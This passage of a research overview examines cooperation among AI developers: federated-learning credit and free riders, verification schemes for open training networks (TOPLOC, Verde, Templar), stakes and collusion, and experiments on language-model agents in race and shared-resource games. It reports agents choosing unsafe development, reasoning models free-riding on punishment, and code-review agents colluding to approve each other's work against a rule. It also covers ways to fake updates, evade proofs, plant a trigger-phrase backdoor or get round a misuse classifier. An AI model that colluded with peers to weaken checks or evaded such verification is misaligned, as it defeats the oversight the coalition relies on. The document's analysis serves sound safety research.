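A thousand records that resemble everyone else's may improve the model less than a hundred rare ones, so counting records is easy but can misjudge a member's contribution. The Shapley value instead credits each member with what it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Grabisch and colleagues applied this rule to their four countries.

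Suppose Ash's data alone would raise a model's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and so would Birch's. Ash and Birch have similar patients, so their data together would add only 18 points. Cedar's patients are different, so its data would add 6 points whether or not the others contribute.

| Order of joining | Ash adds | Birch adds | Cedar adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, Birch, Cedar | 12 | 6 | 6 |
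| Ash, Cedar, Birch | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Birch, Ash, Cedar | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Birch, Cedar, Ash | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Cedar, Ash, Birch | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Cedar, Birch, Ash | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9 | 9 | 6 |

The three values add up to 24, the whole improvement. If the hospitals had counted only what each adds when it joins last, they would have credited Ash and Birch with 6 each and left 6 points unassigned.

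The calculation takes a lot of compute because it requires training and testing a model for every possible group of members. Three members require seven models, ten require 1,023 and twenty require more than a million. Averaging over a random sample of the orders in which members could join takes less compute but gives only an estimate.

A member can also raise its score by duplicating its data. If Ash enrols a subsidiary with a copy of its records, the model gets no better, but Ash and its subsidiary score 5 each, for a total of 10. Birch's score drops from 9 to 8 because Birch is less likely to join before all copies of Ash's data. With nine identical accounts, Ash would score 11.4 in total and Birch 6.6. A consortium of known hospitals can prevent this by allowing each only one account, which is much harder in a network of anonymous volunteers.

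Karimireddy and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the guarantees for such rewards assume members are already willing to contribute the data they have. Dividing the credit fairly won't necessarily lead members to collect more.

### Made-up updates

A member can skip training by sending the server a fabricated update. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) distinguishes static free riders, which never train, from dynamic ones, which have real data and may train honestly for several rounds before they stop.

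The crudest way to fake an update is to send random numbers within a plausible range. A subtler way is to resend the previous round's combined update, which is the difference between the last two shared models. If one of ten equal members does this, nine tenths of the next step comes from honest training and one tenth repeats the last step. The model keeps improving, and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) notes that the attack stays hidden by imitating honest updates. Several free riders using it would send identical updates, so they add a little random noise.

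The server can look for updates that differ suspiciously from the rest. But an honest hospital with unusual patients may also send unusual updates, so a crude filter could exclude the member whose data add the most. The server can also request more information about the training, such as how often each parameter changed. It cannot rerun a sample of the work, as an inspector of a state's data centre could, because that would require the private data.

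Some of these attacks are still hard to detect. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a recent survey, lists even the random-number method as a challenge for detection. A single detection rate would be of little use in the deterrence condition, because the rate depends on the attack, on how similar the members' data are, and on when a dynamic free rider stops training. A detector tuned to known attacks may also miss a new one.

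Even a detector that seems accurate can be a poor basis for expelling members. Suppose one member in twenty is a free rider, and a detector catches 95 percent of fabricated updates but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. On average, half of the members it flags in a round are innocent. If its errors are independent, an honest member has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 20 rounds. A coalition should therefore wait for repeated alarms before expelling anyone, although a dynamic free rider can exploit this by training honestly between fabricated updates.

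### When members join or leave

A newcomer can help or harm the existing members. Suppose Ash and Birch train together and each has an error of 1.5. A third hospital with 5 samples would lower their errors to 1.33, while Cedar, with 25, would raise them to 1.55. By Donahue and Kleinberg's formula, the turning point is 20 samples. All three hospitals gain if the newcomer has fewer than that and lose if it has more, so in this case they would agree on whether it should join.

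Whether an organisation joins also depends on how many others it expects to join. *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (2023) finds that membership can have a tipping point. If potential members expect the coalition to be larger than that but smaller than a stable size, it grows to the stable size. A founder may therefore need to sign up several members at once.

Leaving is easy because the server has already sent every member the latest model and cannot take it back. Han and colleagues assume that a member leaves for good as soon as the shared model works well enough on that member's data. Its departure can make the model much worse for the others, especially if it was the only source of some kind of data. In one of their image-recognition experiments, average accuracy peaked at about 46 percent before anyone left and fell to about 22 percent after several members had left.

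The threat of exclusion also weakens as training progresses, because a member expelled near the end loses only the last few improvements. Han and colleagues propose an algorithm that adjusts each update so that no member becomes satisfied long before the rest. They prove that it can reach a model that satisfies every member without any of them leaving, provided such a model exists. However, the server relies on the errors that members report, so a member that exaggerates its errors could get a satisfactory model early and then leave.

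A departing member's influence also remains in the shared model. Removing that influence, which researchers call unlearning, is simple when the shared result is an average. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar estimate recovery times of 10, 12 and 16 days, and the shared estimate, weighted by how many samples each has, is 14.6 days. If Cedar leaves, the server can subtract Cedar's contribution and get exactly 11 days, the estimate Ash and Birch would have produced on their own.

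Subtracting Cedar's updates doesn't remove all of its influence from a model trained over many rounds. From the second round on, Ash and Birch are training a model that Cedar helped to shape, so their own updates carry some of Cedar's influence. The sure way to remove it is to return to a model from before Cedar joined and repeat all the training since then, with the remaining members computing new updates. Methods that need less computation adjust the finished model to approximate this result.

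When a method adjusts the model without fully retraining it, tests can show that it failed more easily than that it worked. If the adjusted model is still unusually confident about Cedar's patients, some of their influence probably remains, but a model that passes this test may still have influence the test missed. The model's parameters can't settle the question, because different data can in principle produce the same parameters. Convincing proof would need a trustworthy record of the retraining, and it would cover only the coalition's copy. Ash and Birch have no way to remove the influence of their own contributions from the old copy that Cedar still has.

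### From hospitals to AI developers

Donahue and Kleinberg's exact error formulas cover averages and linear regression. No comparable formula exists for a large language model, so nobody can calculate the number of samples at which North or South would leave a joint training run. Core stability may also be harder in more complicated settings. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (2022) calls core stability rare and notes that, for similar public goods, theorists had proved that a core-stable outcome exists only when payoffs are linear.

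The trade-off between noise and bias should still matter to developers, but probably less than to hospitals. Developers can train on much of the same public text, so pooling it would add little. The formula does not include the computing power they could pool. Calculating the Shapley value for three members also requires seven models, which is impractical when each might be very expensive to train.

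Like the treaty models, the formula leaves out rivalry between the members. Suppose a newcomer with 15 samples considers joining Ash and Birch. Joining would reduce its error by 0.027 and theirs by a total of 0.12. The newcomer will stay out if it minds a reduction in their error more than 22 percent as much as it values an equal reduction in its own. Rivals may therefore refuse to train together even when each would get a better model.

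Federated learning may suit AI developers better for a small shared safety tool than for their main products. For example, North, South, East and West could train a classifier to recognise attempts to get help with biological weapons, using each company's private records of misuse. The classifier would be small enough to retrain when a member left, and each company probably has some examples that the others lack. A better classifier would give a rival little commercial advantage. The developers would still have to guard against fabricated updates, and a member that left could study its copy of the classifier to find ways around it.

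## Open networks that train on strangers' computers

Some networks let anyone with suitable hardware help train a model, unlike a federated project whose hospitals know one another. Contributors may be anonymous, leave at any time, and return under another name. These networks rely on automatic checks, scores and deposits instead of trust.

### Checking answers from outside machines

In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from which attempts succeed. Outsiders' machines downloaded the current model, used it to attempt mathematics and coding problems, and uploaded the results (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Trusted machines then used these results to update the model. The outsiders' machines did about four and a half times as much computation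 as the trusted machines.

An outsider could save money by using a smaller model, cutting its answers short or choosing easy problems. INTELLECT-2 therefore uses a formula to assign each machine its problems. An answer that stops before the maximum length must end at a point where the model gave ending a reasonably high probability. Each machine also attaches a proof that it used the right model, made with the method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TOPLOC*.

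A model turns text into lists of internal numbers before it chooses the next token. For every 32 tokens, TOPLOC takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer and compresses them into a 258-byte proof. A trusted validator runs the text through the correct model and compares the resulting numbers with the proof. The validator can process the whole text at once, so checking is up to 100 times faster than generating it. Making the proofs slows a contributor by about 1 percent. INTELLECT-2's validators checked random samples of the files contributors sent, usually within a minute. If a file fails, its sender loses stake and its place in the network.

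In tests by Ong and colleagues, TOPLOC accepted every honest answer and rejected every answer made with a different model, an altered prompt or lower numerical precision than claimed. The tests could have missed rare errors. One set used 400 prompts, and a method that wrongly rejects one honest answer in 500 would have a 45 percent chance of making no mistakes in 400 trials. At that rate, an honest contributor would have a 63 percent chance of eviction by its 500th checked answer.

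TOPLOC also has known weaknesses. A contributor could write an answer with a smaller model, then run the large model over it once to produce a valid proof. INTELLECT-2 has a separate check for this, which looks for answers with too many tokens that the large model would have been unlikely to choose. Contributors' machines also run the tests that decide whether a coding answer is right. The checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe confirm that a reported score is within the allowed range, which would not expose a wrong answer marked as right.

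### Why two honest machines disagree

Repeating a job and comparing digital fingerprints of the results would be simpler, but two machines can get different results from the same program even when neither operator cheats. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

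AI chips split long sums among many processors, and different chips split them differently, which causes small rounding differences. These spread through later calculations, and a difference in a single digit completely changes the fingerprint. A network that required identical fingerprints would therefore punish honest contributors for using different chips.

TOPLOC solves this by tolerating small differences. It compares only the largest numbers because rounding disturbs small ones most. Computers store each number as an exponent, which gives its scale, and a string of digits. With the usual settings, TOPLOC rejects a proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the digits are too far apart. Across the chips and software that Ong and colleagues tested, honest runs differed in at most 28 exponents, while altered prompts changed at least 67. A cheat can still make changes too small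 to distinguish from rounding errors. Ong and colleagues say slight adjustments to a model are much harder to detect, and their method can't reliably tell 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic.

Another solution is to make every machine add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the company Gensyn that does this. Machines then produce exactly the same results, provided their chips follow the same arithmetic standard. This slows computation because the chips can do less work in parallel. Training a model with a billion parameters took 67 percent longer on one type of chip and 374 percent longer on another with less memory. The 2025 version also works only if each contributor uses a single chip, which rules out most large training runs.

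### Settling a dispute with one calculation

Gensyn's Verde uses these exact results to settle disputes between contributors:

1. A client gives the same training job to two trainers, and each submits a fingerprint of its finished model.
2. If the fingerprints differ, both trainers send fingerprints from points along the way. A referee finds the first stretch in which they diverge.
3. The trainers rerun that stretch with more frequent fingerprints, and repeat this until they have isolated a single training step.
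4. They fingerprint every operation within the step. The referee finds the first one on which they disagree and, if necessary, performs it to see who is wrong.

With 20 fingerprints at each stage, a trainer has to repeat less than 6 percent of its work. The referee needs only about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. Most of the cost comes from hiring two trainers. If each also takes 67 percent longer, the job costs about 3.3 times as much as an ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs would make the second trainer unnecessary, but Arun and colleagues say the proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation.

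Verde guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest. This guarantee follows from the procedure, so Arun and colleagues report no measured error rate. They show how to identify a cheat but leave payments and penalties to future work. If both trainers submit the same false result, no dispute arises. Both might be tempted to skip the work because of the verifier's dilemma, but they would have to copy or collude to submit matching fingerprints.

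### Paying for updates that help

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the Templar network's incentive scheme. In each round, contributors train the shared model on their own machines and submit compressed updates. A validator measures the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying an update, and gives higher ratings to updates that reduce the error more. Contributors don't have to follow an exact program, so they can earn a higher rating by processing more data or by finding better settings than the standard ones.

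Validators in the first run could compare only five contributors a round, so they combined the results into a running rating. Contributors can see one another's updates, so one could copy another's. Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own text and tests whether the update helps more on that text than on other text. A copied update should help about equally on both, which pushes the copier's score towards zero. Validators also run quick checks on whether updates arrive on time and in the right format. Each failure cuts part of the score by a quarter, so five failures leave 24 percent of that part.

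A contributor that cheats loses pay, and it loses any influence on the model once it drops out of the top 15. But a single damaging update can do harm before the contributor's rating falls, so the network also rescales updates to keep any one from dominating. Lidin and colleagues report no error rates. In their simulation of three contributors, one that processed more data received a higher rating and one that had fallen behind received a lower rating. These results don't show how often a deliberate attacker would succeed.

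The first run produced a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues then used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). In March 2026 they called this the largest collaborative training run over the internet. They also tightened the copying test, so that a contributor gets a negative score if its updates improve the model more on other text than on its own text.

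Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, though Llama did better on several other tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so open networks remain far behind the frontier. Contributors could leave at any time, so the network kept a few spares ready to replace them. Quick replacement keeps a run going but can't make up for a general shortage of contributors, and participation fell low enough that the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule.

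| | INTELLECT-2 | Verde | Templar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a contributor submits | Attempts at problems, with TOPLOC proofs | Fingerprints of its training run | A compressed update to the model |
| Who checks it | Trusted validators | A referee, if two trainers disagree | Validators, who post a stake |
| Main cost of checking | Running the model over finished text, up to 100 times faster than writing it | A second trainer and slower arithmetic | Measuring the model's error before and after an update |
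| Measured error rate | Zero in TOPLOC's own tests | None reported | None reported |
| What happens to a cheat | Loses stake and is evicted | Is identified; penalty undecided | Loses rating and pay |

### Work done and work that helps

TOPLOC and Verde can show that a contributor performed a particular computation, but not that it was worth performing. If a client asks two Verde trainers to train on worthless text, it gets a bad model even though the training passes Verde's checks. Templar's test provides evidence that an update was useful, but not of how the contributor made it. An update could improve the model on ordinary text while teaching it to misbehave when it sees a rare phrase, which a small random sample of text would probably not contain. Verde could expose this tampering, because the altered training step wouldn't match the agreed program.

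Templar's approach is probably adequate for a group that only wants a better model, but a group that has promised not to do certain training needs evidence of the computation itself, as state inspectors would during a pause.

How to credit useful work is also far from solved. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models*, a research agenda published in April 2026, proposes future work on real-time methods that credit contributors correctly even when some of them are malicious.

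### How large a stake must be

Suppose a contributor saves g by cheating on a job, and random checks catch it with probability p. If it escapes, it keeps the saving. If it is caught, the network cancels the saving by withholding that much pay and also takes its stake, s. Cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − p)g ≤ ps, or s ≥ g(1 − p)/p

With a saving of 100 and a 10 percent chance of detection, the stake must be at least 900. At a 1 percent chance, it must be at least 9,900. If the network has already paid for the job and can't recover the money, the stake must be at least the saving divided by the chance of detection, which is 1,000 at 10 percent.

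Cheap checks therefore let people with less money take part. A stake of 100 is enough if the network checks half of all jobs. Those checks add 0.5 percent to the cost of the work if each one costs a hundredth as much as the job, but 50 percent if the network has to redo the whole job.

The formula also assumes that the stake covers one job at a time. Suppose a contributor completes 100 jobs, and is paid for them, before the first check comes back. It can save 10,000 by cheating on all of them. Checks on 10 percent of the jobs will almost certainly expose it, but it has only one stake to lose, so the stake must be about 10,000. The network could instead delay payment until it has checked the work, though honest contributors would then have to wait for their money.

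### Colluders with the least to lose

A group of contributors may be able to defeat checks that would catch any one of them. *TEEBFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025) studies data-centre operators that jointly guard a secret on secure chips. It assumes that an operator with physical access can always break into its own chips, so the secret is safe only if operators fear the consequences of being caught. At least K operators must collude to steal the secret.

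The easiest coalition to recruit consists of the K operators with the least to lose. If they split the prize equally, the one with the most to lose is the hardest to recruit. Collusion fails if that operator's loss from being caught is at least (1 − p)/p times its share of the prize. This is the stake formula with a share of the prize in place of the saving.

Suppose five operators would lose 100, 200, 500, 700 and 900 if caught, any three of them can steal the secret, and the chance of detection is 15 percent. The easiest three to tempt are those that would lose 100, 200 and 500. The operator that would lose 500 needs a share of at least 88, so a prize of about 265, split equally, is enough to tempt all three. Raising the penalties on the other two operators would not change that figure.

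Assuming equal shares may make the system look safer than it is. If the colluders can pay the most reluctant member more than the others, a prize of about 141 is enough.

Shamis and colleagues estimate that such a system could protect about $1.19 trillion. They assume that three of five operators must collude, that the three can extract 6 percent of the protected value before anyone reacts, and that the chance of detection is again 15 percent. They also assume that the hardest of the three to recruit would lose $135 billion, based on how far a breach might lower the share price of a very large company. The $1.19 trillion estimate requires at least three of the five operators to have $135 billion or more to lose. If anonymous contributors guarded the secret with stakes of $900 each, the system could protect less than $8,000 by the same formula.

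### A leak that keeps paying

A contributor that skips a job saves money once, but one that helps sell a secret may profit for years. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models groups that jointly hold a decryption key, such as the members of a federated-learning project that encrypts its model under a shared key. If enough members sell access, the buyer can read every later round until the key changes. To deter the sale, a one-time penalty has to cover the value of all those rounds, which is v/(1 − δ) if each round is worth v, the discount factor is δ and the key never changes.

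In a worked example, access to one round is worth $50,000 and the discount factor is 0.95. To deter someone from selling a key, the expected penalty has to be $1 million if the key never changes, about $185,000 if it changes every four rounds, and $50,000 if it changes every round. A fine of $500,000 with a 40 percent chance of tracing the leak gives an expected penalty of $200,000. That is enough to deter the sale of a four-round key, but only a fifth of what a permanent key requires.

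The threat of future exclusion is much weaker against a leak than against shirking. In the four-developer example, South gained 4 by shirking once and lost 36 if the others excluded it. Now suppose South can sell a secret that brings in 4 every round, starting immediately. At a discount factor of 0.9, the sale is worth 40, so South sells even if exclusion is certain. Greater patience doesn't help, because it increases both the value of the leak and the loss from exclusion.

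A group can limit the damage from leaks by changing its keys often, or by charging leakers for every round they expose. Both remedies require the group to identify the leakers. Lin and colleagues assume that leakers take no further part in the group, but unidentified leakers will receive the new keys too.

Changing the key does not protect a model that someone has already copied, though the copy loses value as better models appear. If its value fell by 30 percent a round, the penalty in the example would be about $149,000 instead of $1 million. INTELLECT-2's developers avoid the problem by publishing the model, which leaves no secret to sell. Developers that pooled their chips to train a private model could not use this solution.

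### False names and returning cheats

So far, each contributor has had one identity, but in an open network one person may be able to register hundreds. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Suppose Verde chose its two trainers at random from 80 honest contributors and 20 accounts run by one operator. The operator would control both trainers in about 4 percent of jobs. If it opened another 80 accounts, it would control both in 31 percent, and in those jobs nobody would dispute a false result.

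Templar discourages this by basing pay on the square of a contributor's score. Suppose for simplicity that scores are proportional to computing power. An operator with ten chips under one name then has a score of 10, which gives it a weight of 100 when pay is divided. If it splits the chips among ten names, each has a weight of 1, for a total of 10. But the same rule pays an honest person with one chip a hundredth of what the operator gets for ten. Squaring also doesn't stop ten accounts from submitting the same strong update, so Templar also needs the test on assigned text.

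False names also weaken exclusion, because an evicted cheat can register again as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick showed in 2001 that when people can change names freely, newcomers must start at a disadvantage. Existing members can't tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, so they can't treat one well without doing the same for the other.

The payoffs of the four developers show how large the cost must be. A member earns 10 a round by complying, 14 in a round when it cheats, and 6 when excluded. Suppose a cheat can return in the next round by paying an entry cost E. It will do so if E is less than 40, the value of membership to someone who stays forever. Being caught then costs only δE instead of 36, so deterring the cheat requires

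E ≥ (d − c)/(δp)

With a 25 percent chance of detection and a discount factor of 0.9, E must be at least 17.8. Honest newcomers also have to pay E, and a newcomer that expects to stay for five rounds or fewer would do better not to join. If the chance of detection falls to 11 percent, E has to be 40, and even a newcomer that plans to stay forever gains nothing by joining.

Newcomers can bear this cost in several ways:

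| Requirement | Cost to an honest newcomer | Whom it keeps out | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | 17.8, never returned | People who lack the money or plan a short stay | Cheats who gain more per name than the fee |
| Refundable stake | The use of 17.8 while a member | People without spare money | Cheats who withdraw before a check catches them |
| Probation at a payoff of 6 a round | Six rounds without any gain from membership | People who plan a short stay or can't afford to wait | Operators who prepare many names in advance |
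| Verified identity | Anonymity | People without accepted documents or unwilling to show them | Cheats who can borrow or buy identities |

A refundable stake costs honest newcomers much less than a fee. Locking up 17.8 for one round costs only about 1.8, so even a member that leaves after one round gains from joining. A network should return the stake only after it has finished checking the member's work. Probation suits people who have chips but no savings. Templar uses a mild form of probation in which part of each contributor's score starts at zero and rises only as validators test that contributor's updates.

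Verified identity is the only one of these requirements that keeps excluded participants out, so newcomers with acceptable documents aren't penalized for other people's cheating. It also makes the network less open. According to Lidin and colleagues, two earlier internet training runs, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, admitted only approved contributors.

A coalition of the largest AI developers would not need entry fees to stop an excluded member from returning under another name, because developers that large could hardly pass as newcomers. It might still have to decide whether to admit a start-up that an excluded member had secretly financed.

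## AI agents as coalition members

In the coalitions described so far, people decide whether to keep their promises. If developers let AI agents allocate shared chips or run one another's tests, the agents will make some of those decisions. Researchers have begun to measure how agents behave when they face such decisions, mostly in simple games with known payoffs.

### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it by 1.5. A company's payoff for the round depends on both choices:

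| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Company chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. It lasts nine rounds on average, and neither company can plan to defect in the last round because neither knows in advance which round that will be. When the race ends, the company that is further ahead wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level. A winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is a maximum risk p multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe. The loser keeps its round payoffs and faces no setback.

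Two companies that always choose Safe tie, and each expects 50 + 9 = 59. Two that always choose Unsafe would each earn 50 + 18 = 68 without a setback, so if the probability of a setback is p, each expects 68(1 − p). Both companies therefore do better if both always choose Safe once p exceeds about 13 percent. At p = 10 percent, they do slightly better if both always choose Unsafe, with each expecting 61.2. At p = 60 percent, each would expect only 27.2 from doing so.

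Mutual safety can still be hard to sustain. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a company that always chooses Unsafe expects to earn 121.6(1 − p), which is more than 59 if p is below about 51.5 percent. It can do even better by choosing Unsafe once and Safe from then on. In a nine-round race, it would win by half a step and earn 110.4 with a ninth of the maximum risk, so it would expect about 99 even at p = 90 percent. It is therefore never an equilibrium for both companies to always choose Safe once they can use such plans. Of the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare, the only equilibrium at p = 90 percent is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last choice.

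From the second round on, the 340 people who completed the experiment chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. Neither pre-registered prediction held. Raising the risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and people's choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they raced.

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what did predict the choices. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival had just done so. The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. For people who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect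 was slightly in the opposite direction.

Copying thus has stronger support, although the experiment can't prove that one player's choice caused the other's. If players do respond to each other this way, a single mistaken breach could start a race, and coalition members would need a way to explain mistakes before the others respond. The setback in this game also hurts only the winner, whereas in models of rival laboratories a disaster hurts everyone. People might show more or less restraint if their choices endangered others.

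### The same race between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the two-player race with seven language models. Each model played against itself, and the comparison uses 60 player records per model. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often (17 percent of the time), followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent), Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) and GPT-5.4-nano (54 percent). The three Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 percent of the time, and people chose it 56 percent of the time on average.

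The models also responded differently to risk. For five of them, Pham and colleagues give rates over whole races, based on ten races at each level of risk:

| | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from the second round | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
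| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk (10 percent) and almost never at high risk (60 or 90 percent). Two companies trying to maximise their joint payoff would do much the same, since choosing Unsafe gives them a slightly higher payoff at the lowest risk and a much lower one at high risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe less often at the lowest risk, which looks more cooperative but slightly lowers both players' payoffs.

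For races with three to five companies, Pham and colleagues used only the two small OpenAI models, in 180 races:

| Companies | GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of rivals grew. These races can't isolate the effect of an extra company, because adding one also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. Falling behind had no consistent effect either. With no personality in the prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, while GPT-5.4-nano's rates were 84 and 87 percent.

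Instructions mattered far more. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An operator could therefore turn a cooperative agent into a defector by changing a sentence that the other members never see. A coalition that checks only which model an agent uses would miss the change.

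It may also be hard to tell from a Safe choice why the agent made it. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Larger models may well do better, but a coalition can't rely on the deterrence condition if its members can't work out what they would lose by defecting.

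### Choosing whom to work with

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) let six agents sort themselves into groups to answer questions. Two agents ran on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all models from 2024. One agent could move in each round. An arrangement is Nash-stable if no agent would rather work alone or join another group, whether or not that group wants it.

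Guo and colleagues prove that a stable arrangement of agents into groups exists, and can be found quickly, under certain conditions. Replacing a member with a more capable one must never lower a group's value, and any move that benefits the mover must also raise the total value of all groups. The agents must also judge values with errors smaller than half the smallest gap between two groups' values. The last condition failed in the experiment, where the smallest gap was about 0.08 but the agents' choices became unreliable when values differed by less than 0.14 to 0.22.

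The agents still reached a stable arrangement in 41.8 percent of 400 attempts when asked a plain question about their preferences. The rate rose to 58.4 percent when the agents were prompted to reason step by step, and to 73.2 percent when they were guided through each group's skills, expected performance and coordination costs. They also became more consistent, giving the same answer to a repeated question 86 percent of the time, up from 64 percent.

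These figures measure how often no agent said it wanted to move, not whether the groups were worth joining. Guo and colleagues use a formula in which members share the value of their combined skills minus a coordination cost that rises with group size. With the published skill scores, each agent would get at least 0.51 working alone and at most 0.19 in any group. The only stable arrangement under the formula is therefore six agents working separately.

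The experiment is more informative about inconsistency. The stability definitions assume that a member leaves because it expects to gain, but an agent that answers the same question differently each time may leave for no reason, and a higher penalty would not stop it.

### Shared resources and punishment

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each run has five agents, all using the same model. Only the largest and most powerful models ever kept the resource going, and even the best had a survival rate below 54 percent. Communication between the agents was key to sustaining the resource. In some runs, the agents were also told how much they could take before the resource would shrink, since they may have overharvested because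 they didn't foresee the consequences.

Later models differed in their behavior. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents proposed group rules for using a shared resource. DeepSeek-R1 kept adjusting its rule and survived for almost the full 50 steps, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled earlier on more cautious rules. When the resource was plentiful, agents set up to be altruistic sometimes harvested so little that they starved.

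Most coalitions in the earlier sections depend on punishment, which has had mixed results. In a public goods game, each player decides how much of its money, counted in tokens, to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. When people can pay to punish those who give little, contributions in the final round rise by about 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that when language-model agents had the same option, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Agents that received more punishment in one round also did not punish others more in the next.

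*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) seems to contradict this, but it mainly shows that agents can follow an instruction to respond to punishment. Its agents chose between cheap meals, which benefited the group, and expensive ones. The researchers assigned each agent a strategy. Agents called reluctant cooperators ordered expensive meals at first and switched to cheap ones after others punished them. The 2026 result is better evidence of how agents behave when they decide for themselves.

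Sanctions also require members who are willing to impose them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose each round between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. A member gives up one token for each unit of punishment it imposes, so each has an incentive to leave punishment to the others. The paper reports that models trained to reason step by step become free riders in these games.

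A coalition of agents would do better to apply penalties automatically, as the open training networks do with stakes, and to charge them to the operator. The operator has a reason to replace or correct an agent that keeps losing money, even if the agent itself doesn't respond to penalties.

### When one agent replaces another

Most experiments keep the same agents from beginning to end. Many also use copies of one model, which provides only weak evidence about a coalition where each member brings its own model. Cahyono (2026) knows of no study before *Sticky Collusion* that replaces a colluding language-model agent after the collusion has formed.

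In Cahyono's experiment, pairs of agents checked each other's code. A rule allowed them to approve work only after reading a complete log, but the log was too long for the channel between them, and a reward usually favoured approval. The pairs learned to approve each other's work from summaries. Testers who regularly check each other could develop a similar tacit agreement to check less thoroughly.

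Cahyono then wiped one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. If the reward had stopped, the newcomer followed the rule, while the remaining agent usually kept breaking it. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to break the rule too, even if it was a different model. With two of the three models tested, the pair returned to collusion faster than two fresh agents reached it. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion when there was no reward to restart it.

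This was one small experiment, and the rule was impossible to satisfy. Once complete logs could get through, the same agents rejected nearly all the faulty work Cahyono planted. They had learned to waive a pointless requirement, which is a much milder breach than certifying a dangerous model. The experiment still suggests that expelling one of two lax testers may achieve little if the coalition leaves the other tester and the incentive in place.

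### What can be checked about an agent

An AI agent, unlike a company, can be copied to test how it would behave if it had a chance to cheat. The other coalition members could run the copy through thousands of staged opportunities to defect, then reset it and repeat any of them with one detail changed. They could also take digital fingerprints of the agent's model, instructions and memory, and keep a complete record of its actions. With a method such as TOPLOC, they could check that the agent doing the work uses the model they tested.

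These checks cover only what the agent does. East's agent could comply fully with a pause while East's staff train a larger model in a rented data centre. Checks on agents are therefore most useful when the agent controls the resource the agreement covers, for example because the shared chips accept instructions only from agents the members have examined.

### Agents that read each other's code

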